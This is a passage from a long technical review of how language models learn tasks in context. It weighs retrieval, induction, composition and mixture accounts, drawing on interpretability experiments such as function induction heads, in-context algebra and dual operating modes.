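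1. **Previous-token heads** act at the answer in each demonstration. At the "=" in "1+1=", the early layers have already drafted the ordinary answer, 2. The next token is 3, and at that position these heads look back to the "=" and record the discrepancy.
2. **Function induction heads** act at the last "=", where the model must answer "3+3=". They look back to the answers in the demonstrations, pick up the recorded discrepancies and write "+1" into the current state.
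3. **Consolidation heads**, in the last two layers, combine this with the drafted 6 and other information to settle the output.

This circuit works like the copying circuit, but it copies a function instead of a token. In the "Harry Potter" case, the first head labels "Potter" with what came before it, and the second fetches "Potter". In the arithmetic case, the first heads label the 3 with its difference from the expected answer, and later heads fetch that difference and apply it to a new sum. An induction head completes [A][B] … [A] with [B]. The larger circuit completes [A] f([B]) … [C] with f([D]), where B and D are the ordinary answers to A and C, and f(x) = x + 1.

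Patching shows that the previous-token heads affect the answer, and their attention patterns show which tokens they attend to, but the comparison between a drafted 2 and an actual 3 is an interpretation of those facts. The evidence for the function induction heads is much more direct. With 16 demonstrations, Gemma-2 answered 86% of the odd sums correctly. When Ye and colleagues replaced the outputs of six function induction heads with their outputs from the ordinary run, accuracy fell to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing six random heads had minimal effect. The model could still add, so it performs the extra step separately from the sum.

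Ye and colleagues also added the heads' outputs to prompts that repeat a number, such as "2=2, 3=". Each head contributed a different part of the function. One raised the probability of the next number, another lowered that of the number below, and a third raised that of all larger digits. Together, the outputs of the six heads and three weaker ones made the model add one instead of copying the number. The researchers found similar groups of heads in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral, although the consolidation heads in Mistral gave a less consistent signal.

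### Reuse, and where it breaks down

The circuit would be weak evidence about how the model handles new tasks if it worked only for off-by-one addition, so Ye and colleagues disabled the same six heads while Gemma-2 did other tasks that involve a shift. In one, the examples gave sums that were too high by two. In another, each multiple-choice answer moved along by one letter, so B became C. The third was a Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with one a fixed distance down the alphabet, as in c → e and x → z. Accuracy fell substantially on all three tasks, but it stayed above zero on the cipher and the multiple-choice questions, so other components must also contribute.

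Addition in base 8 is the most revealing case. The digits run only from 0 to 7, so 25 + 16 makes 43. Gemma-2 apparently adds in base 10 first and then uses the function induction heads to correct the result. But the correction depends on the sum, and the model rarely made the correction when it should have, even after 32 demonstrations.

| What the base-10 answer needs | Example | Base 10 | Base 8 | Right correction, out of 100 |
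|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 60 + 16 | 76 | 76 | 93 |
| Both digits changed | 13 + 35 | 48 | 50 | 16 |
| Last digit changed | 25 + 16 | 41 | 43 | 14 |

The model had learned that answers sometimes need an increase, but not when. This would be hard to see from its overall accuracy, because many sums have the same answer in both bases. Ye and colleagues claim only to have found one case of function induction, limited to two-step tasks whose second step is a shift. Their finding does not establish that the circuit can work out whatever function the examples follow.

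### Was "+1" already in the model?

The main objection to reading these results as induction is that the models surely all knew how to add one before they saw the prompt, so they may only have inferred which stored function to apply after the sum. The Bayesian version of retrieval also predicts the gradual improvement, such as Gemma-2's rise on single-digit sums from 33% with four demonstrations to 86% with 16. Ordinary addition starts with a high prior, and each off-by-one example shifts some weight to "add, then add one".

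One reply is that "+1" may not be a separate item in the model. Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*, gave models pairs such as 5 → 8 and 1 → 4, whose rule is to add a constant k between 1 and 30. In Llama-3-8B-instruct, they traced most of the information about k to three of the model's 1,024 attention heads. Each head represents k in six dimensions. Four track its last digit using periodic functions, and the other two track its rough size. Replacing these heads' outputs with their average over all values of k cut accuracy from 87% to 43%.

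The model therefore seems to represent "add 3" and "add 17" as settings of one adjustable function, not as two separately stored functions. This is compatible with retrieval, since Chollet's stored programs also take inputs. But the model has to work out k from the differences between outputs and inputs, because a prompt like this one never states it, unlike a prompt that asks for Shakespeare's style by name. Hu and colleagues also found that when one demonstration contributes an erroneous signal, later ones often push in the opposite direction, so the model does more than average its examples.

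Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, found a similar pattern across other tasks and models. They could approximate the function vector for a whole prompt as a weighted sum of parts from the individual demonstrations, with attention giving more weight to the informative and less ambiguous ones. A model should weight demonstrations this way whether it is working out a new function from them or identifying which known task it faces, so the finding fits both views.

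The objection is right that the off-by-one result is limited evidence for induction. The model inferred something the prompt did not state, but it chose from shifts it already had. It also had to combine the shift with ordinary addition, and whether combining known parts makes a new function is a question about composition. Stronger evidence for induction would require a function whose parts have no meaning until the prompt supplies one.

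### Symbols that get their meaning from the prompt

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) gives partial evidence for this view, using patterns of arbitrary tokens. Each prompt follows the pattern ABA or ABB. After two complete examples, such as "lamp river lamp" and "coat nine coat", the model has to finish a third with new tokens. Llama3-70B got 95% right, and associations between the tokens could not have helped because the tokens were random.

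Patching again suggested three stages. Heads in early layers represent each token by its role, A or B, according to which tokens in the example match. Heads in middle layers predict the next role from the earlier examples, and heads in late layers look up the token that currently fills that role. Disabling the most important heads of any one kind quickly drove the probability of the right answer towards zero. The internal states still carried some information about the particular tokens, so the roles were not fully abstract.

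The middle heads work on roles in the way that induction heads work on tokens, but the two groups are mostly different heads. The scores that Yang and colleagues used to identify them had a correlation of only 0.13 across the model. The middle heads largely coincided with the heads that produce function vectors, with a correlation of 0.82. Ye and colleagues, by contrast, found no overlap between function-vector heads and their function induction heads in Llama 2. So the known circuits look more like several specialised procedures with a similar design than one general procedure. A defender of retrieval could again argue that "repeat the first item" is stored, because the pattern is so common.

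Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, made that reply much harder to defend. They trained a four-layer transformer on sequences of 200 facts about finite groups, which are sets of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. One example is a clock with three hours, whose elements are 0, 1 and 2. Combining 2 with 2 gives 1, because the count returns to 0 after 2. In each sequence they assigned the elements at random to 16 symbols, so a symbol that stood for 2 in one sequence could stand for a different element in the next.

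Suppose d, k and p stand for the three hours 0, 1 and 2 in one sequence. The sequence contains the facts "pd = p" and "pk = d", and the model has to complete "pp =". In a group, combining p with different elements always gives different results. That rules out p and d, so the answer is k. The weights could not contain a link between "pp" and k, since that link exists only in this sequence.

To exclude copying, Todd and colleagues tested the model on facts that appeared nowhere else in the sequence, in either order. It was nearly perfect given enough context. It was also nearly perfect on groups of eight elements that were absent from training. They then built sequences that a particular strategy could solve. With 50 facts in the context, the model scored as follows:

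| Strategy that solves the sequence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Copy the same fact | 100% |
| Copy the fact in reverse order (ab from ba) | 98% |
| Spot the element that changes nothing | 99% |
| Rule out impossible answers, as with "pp" | 97% |
| Chain several facts together | 60% |

Interventions on the model's internal states confirmed that it uses the first four. It learned to copy before it learned to rule out answers, and its accuracy on facts it couldn't copy rose abruptly during training.

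The model seems to have partly learned some general rules, rather than to be recognising a stored group and matching the symbols to its elements. A single group of eight elements has more than 500 million possible assignments to 16 symbols, so the model can't have a stored function for each. Its success on unfamiliar groups and its weakness at chaining also count against a fixed list of group types. In the chaining sequences, the facts in the prompt determine the answer for any group that fits them, so a model that had correctly identified the group and the symbols should get them right. The pattern of errors fits partial learning of the rules better.

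Those rules still came from training. The model did poorly when Todd and colleagues replaced the groups with structures that obey none of the group laws, though in such structures a missing fact generally can't be worked out from the others. The retrieval view fits this model only if "retrieve" can mean retrieving a procedure that deduces the answer, and then it no longer differs from the induction view. But this small model was trained throughout on reassigned symbols, as Garg's was on new linear functions. A language model trained on ordinary text gets far less training of this kind.

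Language models have had more trouble with new meanings. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) placed unrelated words on a hidden grid and showed models a long walk from neighbour to neighbour. In open models with 4 to 27 billion weights, the internal states for the words came to reflect the grid. An attention head that mixes each word with the previous one might be enough to cause this, because the previous word in such a walk is always a neighbour. The models then saw pairs of words that followed a rule such as "move two steps down" and had to apply it to another word. Their accuracy was about 40% on a four-by-four grid, and they generally struggled elsewhere. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, frontier models of 2025, did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids.

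*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) tested models on invented languages and found that models generally carried out rules more easily when the rules reused familiar tokens and meanings than when the rules required extensive remapping. The wug task is fairly easy by that standard, since "big" and "many" keep their usual meanings and only the endings are new.

Stating the new meanings explicitly helps even more. When Lepori and colleagues listed each word with its coordinates instead of showing a walk, some open models exceeded 75% on the four-by-four grid, and the two Gemini models they tested reached the maximum score. The models still had to infer the rule from pairs, because no one in these experiments told them the rule itself, such as "move two steps down" or "add one to every sum". Such an instruction contains no surprising answer for the previous-token heads to compare with a drafted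 answer, so at least the first step of the off-by-one circuit would have to work differently.

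## The composition view: a new function is built from known parts

"Give the antonym of each word, spelled backwards" contains no examples from which a model could infer a rule. It does name two operations, though, and its grammar gives their order. A model that can already find antonyms and reverse words only has to connect the two in that order. (Reversing "hot" first would give "toh", which has no antonym.)

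On the composition view, a model follows instructions for a new task by combining operations it already knows. It can't retrieve the whole function, because it never stored it, and it doesn't infer a rule from data, as a model does when it learns off-by-one addition from a list of odd sums. The view also explains how a finite model could follow a huge variety of instructions. Ten operations in sequences of five make 100,000 tasks, and in general D operations and T steps make D^T. Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* that training on roughly D of those tasks can in principle be enough for all of them. Their transformers generalised in this way on parity functions, which depend on whether an odd number of chosen bits are 1, but they used demonstrations and written-out steps.

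### Unfamiliar wordings and unfamiliar tasks

If training never paired "revert" with replying, then "please revert with the numbers" is an unfamiliar wording of a familiar task. Tong and colleagues argue that demonstrations can make up for this. Their bound on the error has roughly the form

error ≲ β · exp(c − αN)

where N is the number of demonstrations, α measures how strongly each one favours the intended task over its rivals, c is the cost of the odd wording, and β covers other fixed effects. If c is 3 and α is 0.5, six demonstrations cancel the cost and further ones shrink the error. A bare description comes with no demonstrations, so nothing offsets the cost.

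Odd wording causes more trouble when it varies between demonstrations. Tong and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B, an open model with 235 billion weights, three-digit addition problems with the wrong operator sign. When every example used "×" for addition, the model's confidence in the correct digits stabilised as the number of examples rose towards 50. When the sign varied between "×", "/" and "−", its confidence kept fluctuating.

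For an unfamiliar task, demonstrations alone aren't enough, and the model needs a plan made of familiar steps. Write q_k for the chance that step k goes wrong when all the earlier steps went right. For a plan with K steps,

chance of a wrong answer ≤ q₁ + q₂ + … + q_K

Five steps that each fail 2% of the time therefore give an error of at most 10%.

Tong and colleagues tested this on small transformers that did arithmetic modulo 17, where the numbers return to 0 after 16. They trained the models on only three operations: add 1, double, and subtract 3. The new task was 2x − 1, which is equivalent to doing all three in that order, as in 5 → 6 → 12 → 9. They compared direct answers with answers that followed this plan. They also tried a plan of equal length whose first two steps were absent from training: add 2, double and subtract 2, then subtract 3. It gives the same answers (5 → 7 → 12 →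 9). The error rates were:

| Demonstrations | Direct answer | Plan with trained steps | Plan with untrained steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.4% | 45.6% | 87.7% |
| 4 | 97.4% | 7.2% | 87.7% |
| 16 | 96.3% | 1.6% | 90.4% |
| 64 | 96.5% | 0.8% | 89.8% |

The direct answers were no better than choosing one of the three trained operations at random, which would be wrong about 96% of the time. The last column shows that writing intermediate results wasn't enough to help. With four demonstrations, the whole plan had an error rate of 7.2%, just under the bound of 7.4% given by the sum of the error rates of the three trained steps.

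Tong and colleagues found similar behaviour in a larger model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights. They trained it on six-digit addition and a few other simple steps, then asked it for seven-digit sums. The model did much better with a plan that split off the last digit and used only steps it had been trained on than when it answered directly. When the plan required unfamiliar seven-digit additions, it did worse than with no plan.

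In all these experiments, the researchers wrote the plan. The results show that a model can carry out a new task by following familiar steps, but not that it can work out for itself that "add 1, double, subtract 3" computes "2x − 1".

### Composition inside the network

When a model answers directly, any composition has to happen across its layers. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Chain-of-Thought*, looked for it in four open models with 3 to 8 billion weights. One of their 15 tasks was to give a word's antonym with a capital letter, turning "fast" into "Slow". They showed a model five examples but blocked its attention to them from a chosen layer onwards. When the block started early enough, the model often gave the result of a single step, such as "slow", but when it started a few layers later, the model gave "Slow". The model had apparently picked up the two parts of the task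 at different depths.

Its internal states also favoured "slow" in the middle layers before "Slow" overtook it. Yang and colleagues then took the average state from prompts for the combined task and patched it into prompts that gave a word and no examples. In Llama 3.1 (8 billion), this recovered 92% of the benefit of demonstrations for antonyms but 24% for capitalisation. Across six combined tasks, the average recovery for a part was 66%. Some parts therefore exist in a form the model can reuse, while others seem to depend on the previous step.

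Those prompts all used demonstrations, but Yang and colleagues also ran a smaller test of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on 69 written requests, each with a list of constraints. The model picked up constraints on format, such as JSON output, rather suddenly between layers 17 and 20, and constraints on tone and content more gradually. This is some evidence that models process the parts of a written description at different depths too, but it comes from one model, and another language model did the scoring.

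A model doesn't always compute a composite function step by step. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) decoded the internal states of Llama 3 (3 billion parameters) on a range of two-step tasks. When the model turned "bogus" into "auténtico", the Spanish for its antonym, they found a clear trace of "authentic" in the intermediate states. When it went from a film to its director's birth year, they found no trace of the director. The model may have stored the link between film and year directly, in which case it answers by retrieval alone.

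Khandelwal and Pavlick also measured how often models fail at a combination when they can do both steps. Across four tasks, the failure rate fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% for the largest, which has 405 billion weights. Combining the steps was itself difficult. Accumulated errors don't explain the failures well, because the models got each step right for the same inputs when asked separately. The task most like the backwards task was to drop a word's last letter and reverse the rest, so that "responsible" becomes "lbisnopser". Llama 3 (3 billion) got both the steps and the combination right for fewer than ten of 2,946 words.

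### Instructions for tasks held out of training

FLAN, a Google model with 137 billion weights, was used in an early test of unseen instructions. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) sorted 62 datasets into 12 types of task. To test the model on one type, they tuned it only on the others. Without demonstrations, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. Versions tuned on the same data without written instructions did much worse. Tuning harmed performance on unseen tasks in models with 8 billion weights or fewer, perhaps because the training tasks used up their capacity, but models much smaller than FLAN now follow instructions well.

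But leaving a task out of tuning doesn't remove it from pretraining. The web has many translations and questions about passages, so FLAN may have retrieved these tasks once tuning had taught it how to respond. Hewitt and colleagues' results with untuned models make this more plausible.

Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, avoided the problem by training small transformers from scratch on artificial instructions. Each instruction gave a rule such as "ab → q" and a string, and the model had to replace the first match, turning "xabz" into "xqz". They kept the training set at a million examples and varied the number of rules. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply new ones, although they had seen thousands of examples of each training rule. Generalisation appeared abruptly at around 400 rules, and models trained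 on 1,000 or more always generalised, even with only a handful of examples per rule.

The variety of the rules mattered as well as their number. Models trained only on one kind of regular string, such as "aaabbbccc", scored zero on less regular ones. Training on a mix of three kinds of regular string solved this, provided there were more than 500 rules.

These models learned a single operation, "find this and replace it with that", and took the details from the instruction, much as in the wug task. Zhang and colleagues came closer to composition when they fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to replace a word in a sentence and then encrypt the replacement with a Caesar cipher. When trained on too few distinct instructions, the model handled only the sentences that needed no change. But every instruction asked for the same two steps in the same order, so the model could have learned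 them as a single operation.

A better example of new combinations comes from neuroscience. Riveland and Pouget (2024), in *Natural language instructions induce compositional generalization in networks of neurons*, trained recurrent networks on simple laboratory tasks, such as responding in the direction of the stronger, or the weaker, of two stimuli. A pretrained language model converted each written instruction into a vector that specified the task for the network. Each network trained on 45 of the 50 tasks and then attempted the other five using only their instructions.

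| Source of the task vector | Average score on unseen tasks |
|---|---|
| Arbitrary code for each task | 39% |
| Counts of the words in the instruction | 64% |
| Largest GPT-2 model | 68% |
| Large SBERT model, tuned on the meaning of sentences | 83% |
| Hand-coded features of each task | 88% |

The best networks did use the instructions, since their performance fell the most when they were given the instruction for a different task. Word counts alone account for more than half of the gain from 39% to 83%, because words like "weaker" reveal so much about the task. Yin and colleagues found something similar with scrambled definitions. When Riveland and Pouget held out several closely related tasks together, the best score fell to 72%, the same as with hand-coded features.

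They also found out how the best networks did it. In one unseen task, stimuli arrived through two channels, and the network had to respond to the weaker one in channel 1. It had practised picking the stronger stimulus in both channels, but the weaker one only in channel 2. In the SBERT-based network, the step from "stronger" to "weaker" had much the same direction for both channels, so that roughly

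weaker₁ ≈ stronger₁ + (weaker₂ − stronger₂)

This held for both the instruction vectors and the network's activity, and the network scored 82% on the task. The network that used the largest GPT-2 lacked this regularity and scored 6%.

The arithmetic is the same as in word2vec's king − man + woman, and someone who holds Chollet's view could call it interpolation between stored programs. The arithmetic combines features of a task rather than steps, so it doesn't show that a network can run one learned function on the output of another, as "the antonym, spelled backwards" requires. The tasks also shared a small set of features, so a new task was never very far from those the network had practised.

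### Instructed learning in people

People can often do a new task correctly at the first attempt after someone explains it, which psychologists call rapid instructed task learning. *Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?* (Kumar, 2026) reviews experiments in which people immediately apply arbitrary pairings of new stimuli and responses with high accuracy. Macaques need many practice trials to learn even simple pairings. Kanzi, a bonobo, carried out dozens of short English commands, such as "Put your ball on the pine needles", at about the level of a toddler. Kumar proposes that evolution gave humans a bias towards treating language as a guide to action, and that instruction tuning gives language models something similar.

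Brain imaging partly supports the composition view in people. When someone reads a new instruction, areas at the front of the brain represent the task before the person has practised it. The links between frontal and parietal areas then change with the task, and researchers can identify the task from the pattern of links in the same way whether it is new or practised. This suggests that people reuse existing parts. *Abstract rule generalization for composing novel meaning recruits a frontoparietal control network* connects a similar network with working out new meanings from familiar pieces, as readers do with "un-reject-able-ish".

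Kumar presents a hypothesis without new experiments, and the animal comparison is hard to interpret because macaques lack language. The hypothesis does predict that disrupting the frontal areas while people read an instruction should impair new tasks but spare practised ones. Kumar also suggests comparing how people and tuned models behave on the same new tasks. If the two failed on different tasks, first-attempt success in people would be weak evidence of how models achieve it.

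### Writing the steps out

A model that reasons in writing can do part of the composition in the text. Once it has written "cold", the rest of the backwards task is "spell this word backwards", a much more familiar request. The later step no longer depends on finding an intermediate result inside the network.

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a task as a graph in which each step points to the steps that need its result. A written solution puts the steps in an order that respects those links. The backwards task has only one such order, but other tasks have several. If the instruction is "add the number of letters in the antonym to the number in the synonym" and the word is "hot", the model can work out "cold" or "warm" first. It then has to look back at the text it has written for both counts before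 it can answer 8.

Reasoning models seem to combine steps better. On the four tasks of Khandelwal and Pavlick, GPT-4o failed at 49% of the combinations whose individual steps it could do, while OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini failed at 18%. The corresponding figures for two DeepSeek models were 41% and 31%. OpenAI hasn't disclosed enough about o4-mini to show that the written steps caused the whole difference between it and GPT-4o.

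Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, found that adding intermediate results to examples of combined tasks didn't reliably help models, because they sometimes applied a skill at the wrong step. Accuracy improved when the researchers rewrote the single-skill examples as combined examples with missing steps, which showed where each skill belonged in the sequence.

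### Where the plan comes from

A model with all the parts may still fail to infer that a task combines them. Liu and colleagues used "\*" to mean "replace each word with its opposite" and "#" to mean "swap the two words", so the right output for "\* Rich Humble #" is "Proud Poor". They gave 12 open models examples of each operation alone and of both together. Extra examples of the combination improved performance, but extra examples of the single operations generally reduced it. Models often carried out only one operation, for example by answering "Poor Proud". We would expect this kind of error from a model that selects one stored function. However, these models had to learn what the symbols meant from examples, and a written instruction such as "give the opposites in reverse order" makes it much clearer that both operations apply.

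He and colleagues removed that doubt by listing the operations in order. A typical prompt gives the list [1, 2, 3] and asks the model to insert 4 at position 2, delete position 0, and insert 5 at position 1. Counting positions from 0, the answer is [2, 5, 4, 3]. They trained Qwen3 (4 billion parameters) on either single operations or sequences, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. Training on single operations did little or nothing for sequences that mixed insertions and deletions, but training on sequences improved both. So the ability to do each operation wasn't enough, even with the plan in the prompt. He and colleagues attribute this partly to accumulating errors and partly to the intermediate lists, which can differ from those the model saw in single-operation training.

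Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that a model can, at least to some extent, learn combining as a general skill. After a model had learned several string functions separately, reinforcement learning taught it to combine them in new ways, including in longer chains than it had practised. The skill also carried over to a different kind of task for which the model knew only the parts. Next-token training on the same data had none of these effects.

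*Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning extended a model's ability on chains of algebra problems from two parts to between three and five when its earlier training included some two-part examples. Without those examples the model did not improve, even though it could solve the individual problems. This result can be reconciled with that of Yuan and colleagues if models learn to combine steps from examples of combining, and if the model Yuan and colleagues used had met enough of these in pretraining, but neither result establishes this.

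It would suit the retrieval view well. "Do the first thing, then do the second thing to the result" would be one more stored function, which takes other functions as its inputs:

compose(h, g)(x) = h(g(x))

This account is convincing for "the antonym, spelled backwards". The phrase names both functions to be combined, and its grammar is so common that a model could easily have learned which one to apply first. On this account, the model induces a new function by retrieving only three it already knows: finding an antonym, reversing a spelling, and applying one function to the result of another.

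The account is less convincing when the description gives a goal but not the steps. Nothing in "add 1,234,561 and 1,323,212" suggests splitting off the last digit. "List these cities by the age of their mayors" leaves out the steps of finding each mayor, finding each mayor's age and sorting. A model might retrieve a plan from a similar request, which is retrieval. Or it might try out a plan in writing and revise it when it fails, which is closer to induction because the model works out the plan from the problem itself.

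*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* gives evidence that models can find plans that nobody showed them. A transformer first learned simple rules for rewriting symbols, and was then rewarded only for correct final answers. After this second stage, it solved held-out problems that it had rarely solved before, even when it had been given many more attempts. But it developed these strategies during training, while its weights were still changing, so they were already among the functions it could retrieve when it was tested.

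## The mixture view: both processes exist in one model

On the mixture view, a single model can select a function it already has and can also work one out from the prompt. For example, a model that gives "cold" as the antonym of "hot" may also write "wug-or-nak" when the prompt defines those endings. Only the antonym can have come from training, so one account may not fit both answers. The mixture view is plausible but hard to test, because almost any behaviour fits some mixture. The best evidence would show one process failing while the other still works. Researchers have looked for such evidence almost entirely in prompts with demonstrations.

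### Recognition and learning under altered labels

Pan and colleagues tried to separate the two processes by changing the labels in demonstrations, using random labels to test recognition and arbitrary symbols to test learning. They ran both tests, along with ordinary prompts, on GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models with 350 million to 175 billion weights, using 16 classification datasets. In the symbol test, a positive review might be labelled "1" and a negative one "0". Because "0" already leans negative in ordinary text, they randomly reassigned the symbols for every prompt.

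With random labels, even the smallest models beat chance after eight demonstrations, by about 10 percentage points for GPT-3 and 5 for OPT. Larger models did hardly better. With arbitrary symbols as labels, only the large models gained much from extra demonstrations. After 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with these symbols as with the correct ordinary labels. The gains were steeper for judging sentiment than for the harder task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

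This suggests two abilities, but the symbol test doesn't completely isolate in-context learning. A model that labels reviews "1" and "0" still has to tell praise from complaint, which it learned to do in pretraining. It may use the prompt only to learn that "1" means "positive".

Ordinary prompts, which let both abilities operate, gave the best accuracy overall. But Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* that recognition and learning compete during pretraining, and that in-context learning was worse where the competition was stronger. Their adaptive combination of two small models outperformed a model with more than twice as many weights.

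### Why more demonstrations can make a model worse

On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, Brown and colleagues found that GPT-3's score fell from 76.2% with no demonstrations to 72.5% with one, then rose to 86.4% with several. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (Lin and Lee, 2024) explains such dips with a mathematical model in which retrieval comes first and learning later.

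In their model, training tasks come in groups. Each task is a linear function, and the tasks in a group have similar slopes and similar inputs. Given a prompt, an ideal predictor does two things at once. It re-weights the groups, so that those that fit the prompt count for more, and it shifts each group's expected slope towards the slope in the demonstrations. For a single number x, the prediction is

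ŷ = x · Σ_m π̃_m w̃_m

where π̃_m is the updated weight of group m and w̃_m is its updated slope. Lin and Lee speak of task retrieval when re-weighting has the larger effect, and of task learning when shifting does.

Their simplest case of a rise and fall in error has two equally common groups. The "falling" group has slopes near −1 and inputs around 1, while the "rising" group has slopes near 1 and inputs around −1. The task in the prompt has a slope of 1 but inputs around 1, so its inputs resemble those of the falling group and its outputs fit the rising group. If the query is x = 1, the right answer is 1, and the prediction develops like this:

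1. With no demonstrations, the query is the only evidence. An input of 1 is typical of the falling group, so that group gets most of the weight and the prediction is already negative.
2. The first demonstrations make it worse. Their inputs favour the falling group and their outputs favour the rising one, but training outputs were noisy, so the inputs count for more. On average, each demonstration multiplies the odds on the falling group by about 2.7. After five, the predictor is almost certain of the wrong group.
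3. Each demonstration also moves the falling group's slope slightly upwards. The movement is slow because slopes within a group hardly varied in training, so the predictor needs a lot of evidence to accept an unusual one. After hundreds of demonstrations, this movement brings the error down.

For demonstrations of average informativeness, the formulas give these values:

| Demonstrations | Weight of falling group | Its slope | Prediction | Squared error |
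|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | −1.00 | −0.76 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 0.999 | −0.99 | −0.99 | 3.9 |
| 800 | 1.000 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.0 |
| 7,200 | 1.000 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.04 |

The predictor keeps the wrong group and gradually corrects that group's slope, but never switches to the rising group. Lin and Lee prove that, if the tasks within each group are similar enough, error must rise at first whenever the most misleading group gives a higher error than the predictor has with no demonstrations.

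They also showed GPT-3.5 the question "What is the color of apple?" with its Korean translation, followed by the same question about a banana. The model answered the second question in Korean, saying that bananas are yellow, instead of translating the question. It had apparently retrieved the task of question answering because the inputs were questions. It is less clear whether GPT-3's dip on LAMBADA has the same cause. Xie and colleagues attributed the dip to the unfamiliar format of prompts with demonstrations.

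Retrieval can also help at first and then give way to learning. Lin and Lee gave GPT-4 sums of two-digit numbers with "(?)" in place of the plus sign and answers that were always one too high. They counted how often the model gave the ordinary sum and how often it followed the demonstrations:

| Demonstrations | Ordinary sum | Sum plus one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 63.8% | 1.7% |
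| 2 | 66.1% | 4.1% |
| 4 | 50.7% | 39.5% |
| 8 | 20.7% | 75.6% |
| 16 | 14.9% | 83.2% |

Lin and Lee interpret this as the model retrieving addition and then learning the unusual rule. But as with Gemma-2's off-by-one sums, a model that only weighs stored tasks could shift in the same way. Lin and Lee's extension of Min's experiment with random labels is harder to explain by retrieval alone. Min and colleagues had used at most 32 demonstrations and found that random labels did little harm. When Lin and Lee used more, the error rates of models including Mistral 7B and GPT-4 began to climb, as if the models had started to fit the random labels.

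Lin and Lee's theory shows that two modes of behaviour don't require two mechanisms, because re-weighting and shifting both follow from a single application of Bayes' rule. Even the "learned" task had a non-zero prior, since the slopes in each group are distributed in every direction, however thinly. The predictor therefore never goes outside the support of its training tasks, strictly defined. Showing that a model has two separate processes requires examining its internals.

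### Two subspaces in small transformers

Yan and colleagues did this with small transformers trained from scratch. Besides loaded dice, they used linear functions and Markov chains, which are sequences in which each symbol's probabilities depend on the symbol before it. Three "major" tasks made up 90% of the training sequences, and up to 1,024 "minor" tasks made up the rest. With all 1,024, each minor task appeared in about one sequence in 10,000. The novel test tasks were newly drawn from the same distribution.

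In the retrieval mode, the model mixes the tasks it has memorised according to how probable each one is. Yan and colleagues measured a task vector for each major task by averaging the model's internal state over many long sequences from that task and subtracting the average over all the tasks. They found that the state at position t is approximately

h_t ≈ μ_t + Σ_k β_k θ_k + ν_s

where μ_t is the overall average, θ_k is the vector for task k, and ν_s encodes the current symbol. The coefficients β_k add up to 1 and closely track the probability of each task given the sequence so far. With three tasks, the vectors form a triangle. The state starts near its centre and moves towards one corner as evidence accumulates.

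The state's position in the triangle also affects the model's predictions. When Yan and colleagues moved the state to a random point in the triangle, the predictions moved towards the corresponding mixture of tasks. For Markov chains, the KL divergence between the predictions and that mixture fell from 0.23 to 0.06. It fell only to 0.14 when they swapped two of the corners, so each corner corresponds to a particular task.

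In the learning mode, the model predicts from statistics of the context. For a new die it tallies the faces, for a Markov chain it counts which symbols follow which, and for a linear function it fits the points. The triangle can't represent every possible die, because it lies in a plane, where two numbers fix any position, and describing an arbitrary die takes five (the sixth probability follows from the others). In models trained with many minor tasks, the states for novel tasks started out largely inside the task subspace and left it as the model learned to handle those tasks. They ended up nearly at right angles to the plane, though that alone means little, because most directions in a 128-dimensional space are nearly at right angles to any given plane.

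Yan and colleagues then suppressed each subspace in turn and measured how much of the benefit of context the model lost:

| Training data | Suppressed subspace | Loss on familiar tasks | Loss on novel tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | Task vectors | 211% | 12% |
| Dice | Context statistics | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | Task vectors | 132% | 13% |
| Markov chains | Context statistics | 2% | 100% |
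| Linear functions | Task vectors | 84% | −1% |
| Linear functions | Context statistics | 3% | 85% |

Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. Damage to one part impairs one ability and spares the other, while damage elsewhere does the reverse. This is much stronger evidence for two processes than any error curve, because if a single computation served both kinds of task, damaging it should have impaired both.

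A loss above 100% means that the model did worse than it would have without context. Suppose its prediction error is 1.8 with no context and 1.3 with a long one, a benefit of 0.5. If suppression raises the error from 1.3 to 1.8, the loss is 100%. If the error reaches 2.3, the loss is 200%. This can happen because the experimenters subtracted more than the whole component. For the task vectors in the dice model, they subtracted 1.5 times its value, which left half of it pointing the opposite way. A state that had pointed to the right die now pointed away from it, so the model made misleading predictions instead of uninformed ones. The factor for the task vectors was 2 for linear functions and 2.5 for Markov chains, so the percentages shouldn't be read as each subspace's share of the benefit. The strength of the suppression doesn't explain the losses by itself, because suppressing random directions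 as strongly as the context-statistics subspace caused a loss of at most 3%.

To find the subspace that carries context statistics, the experimenters searched for directions whose suppression most harmed predictions on minor tasks, excluding the task vectors. This criterion made harm to novel tasks likely, and excluding the task vectors made it easier to spare familiar ones. But the search used no sequences from familiar tasks, so it did not guarantee that they would be spared, and suppressing the task vectors had a selective effect without any search. The separation is clean only in the middle layers. In the last layer of the dice model, suppressing context statistics also reduced performance on familiar tasks by about 80%.

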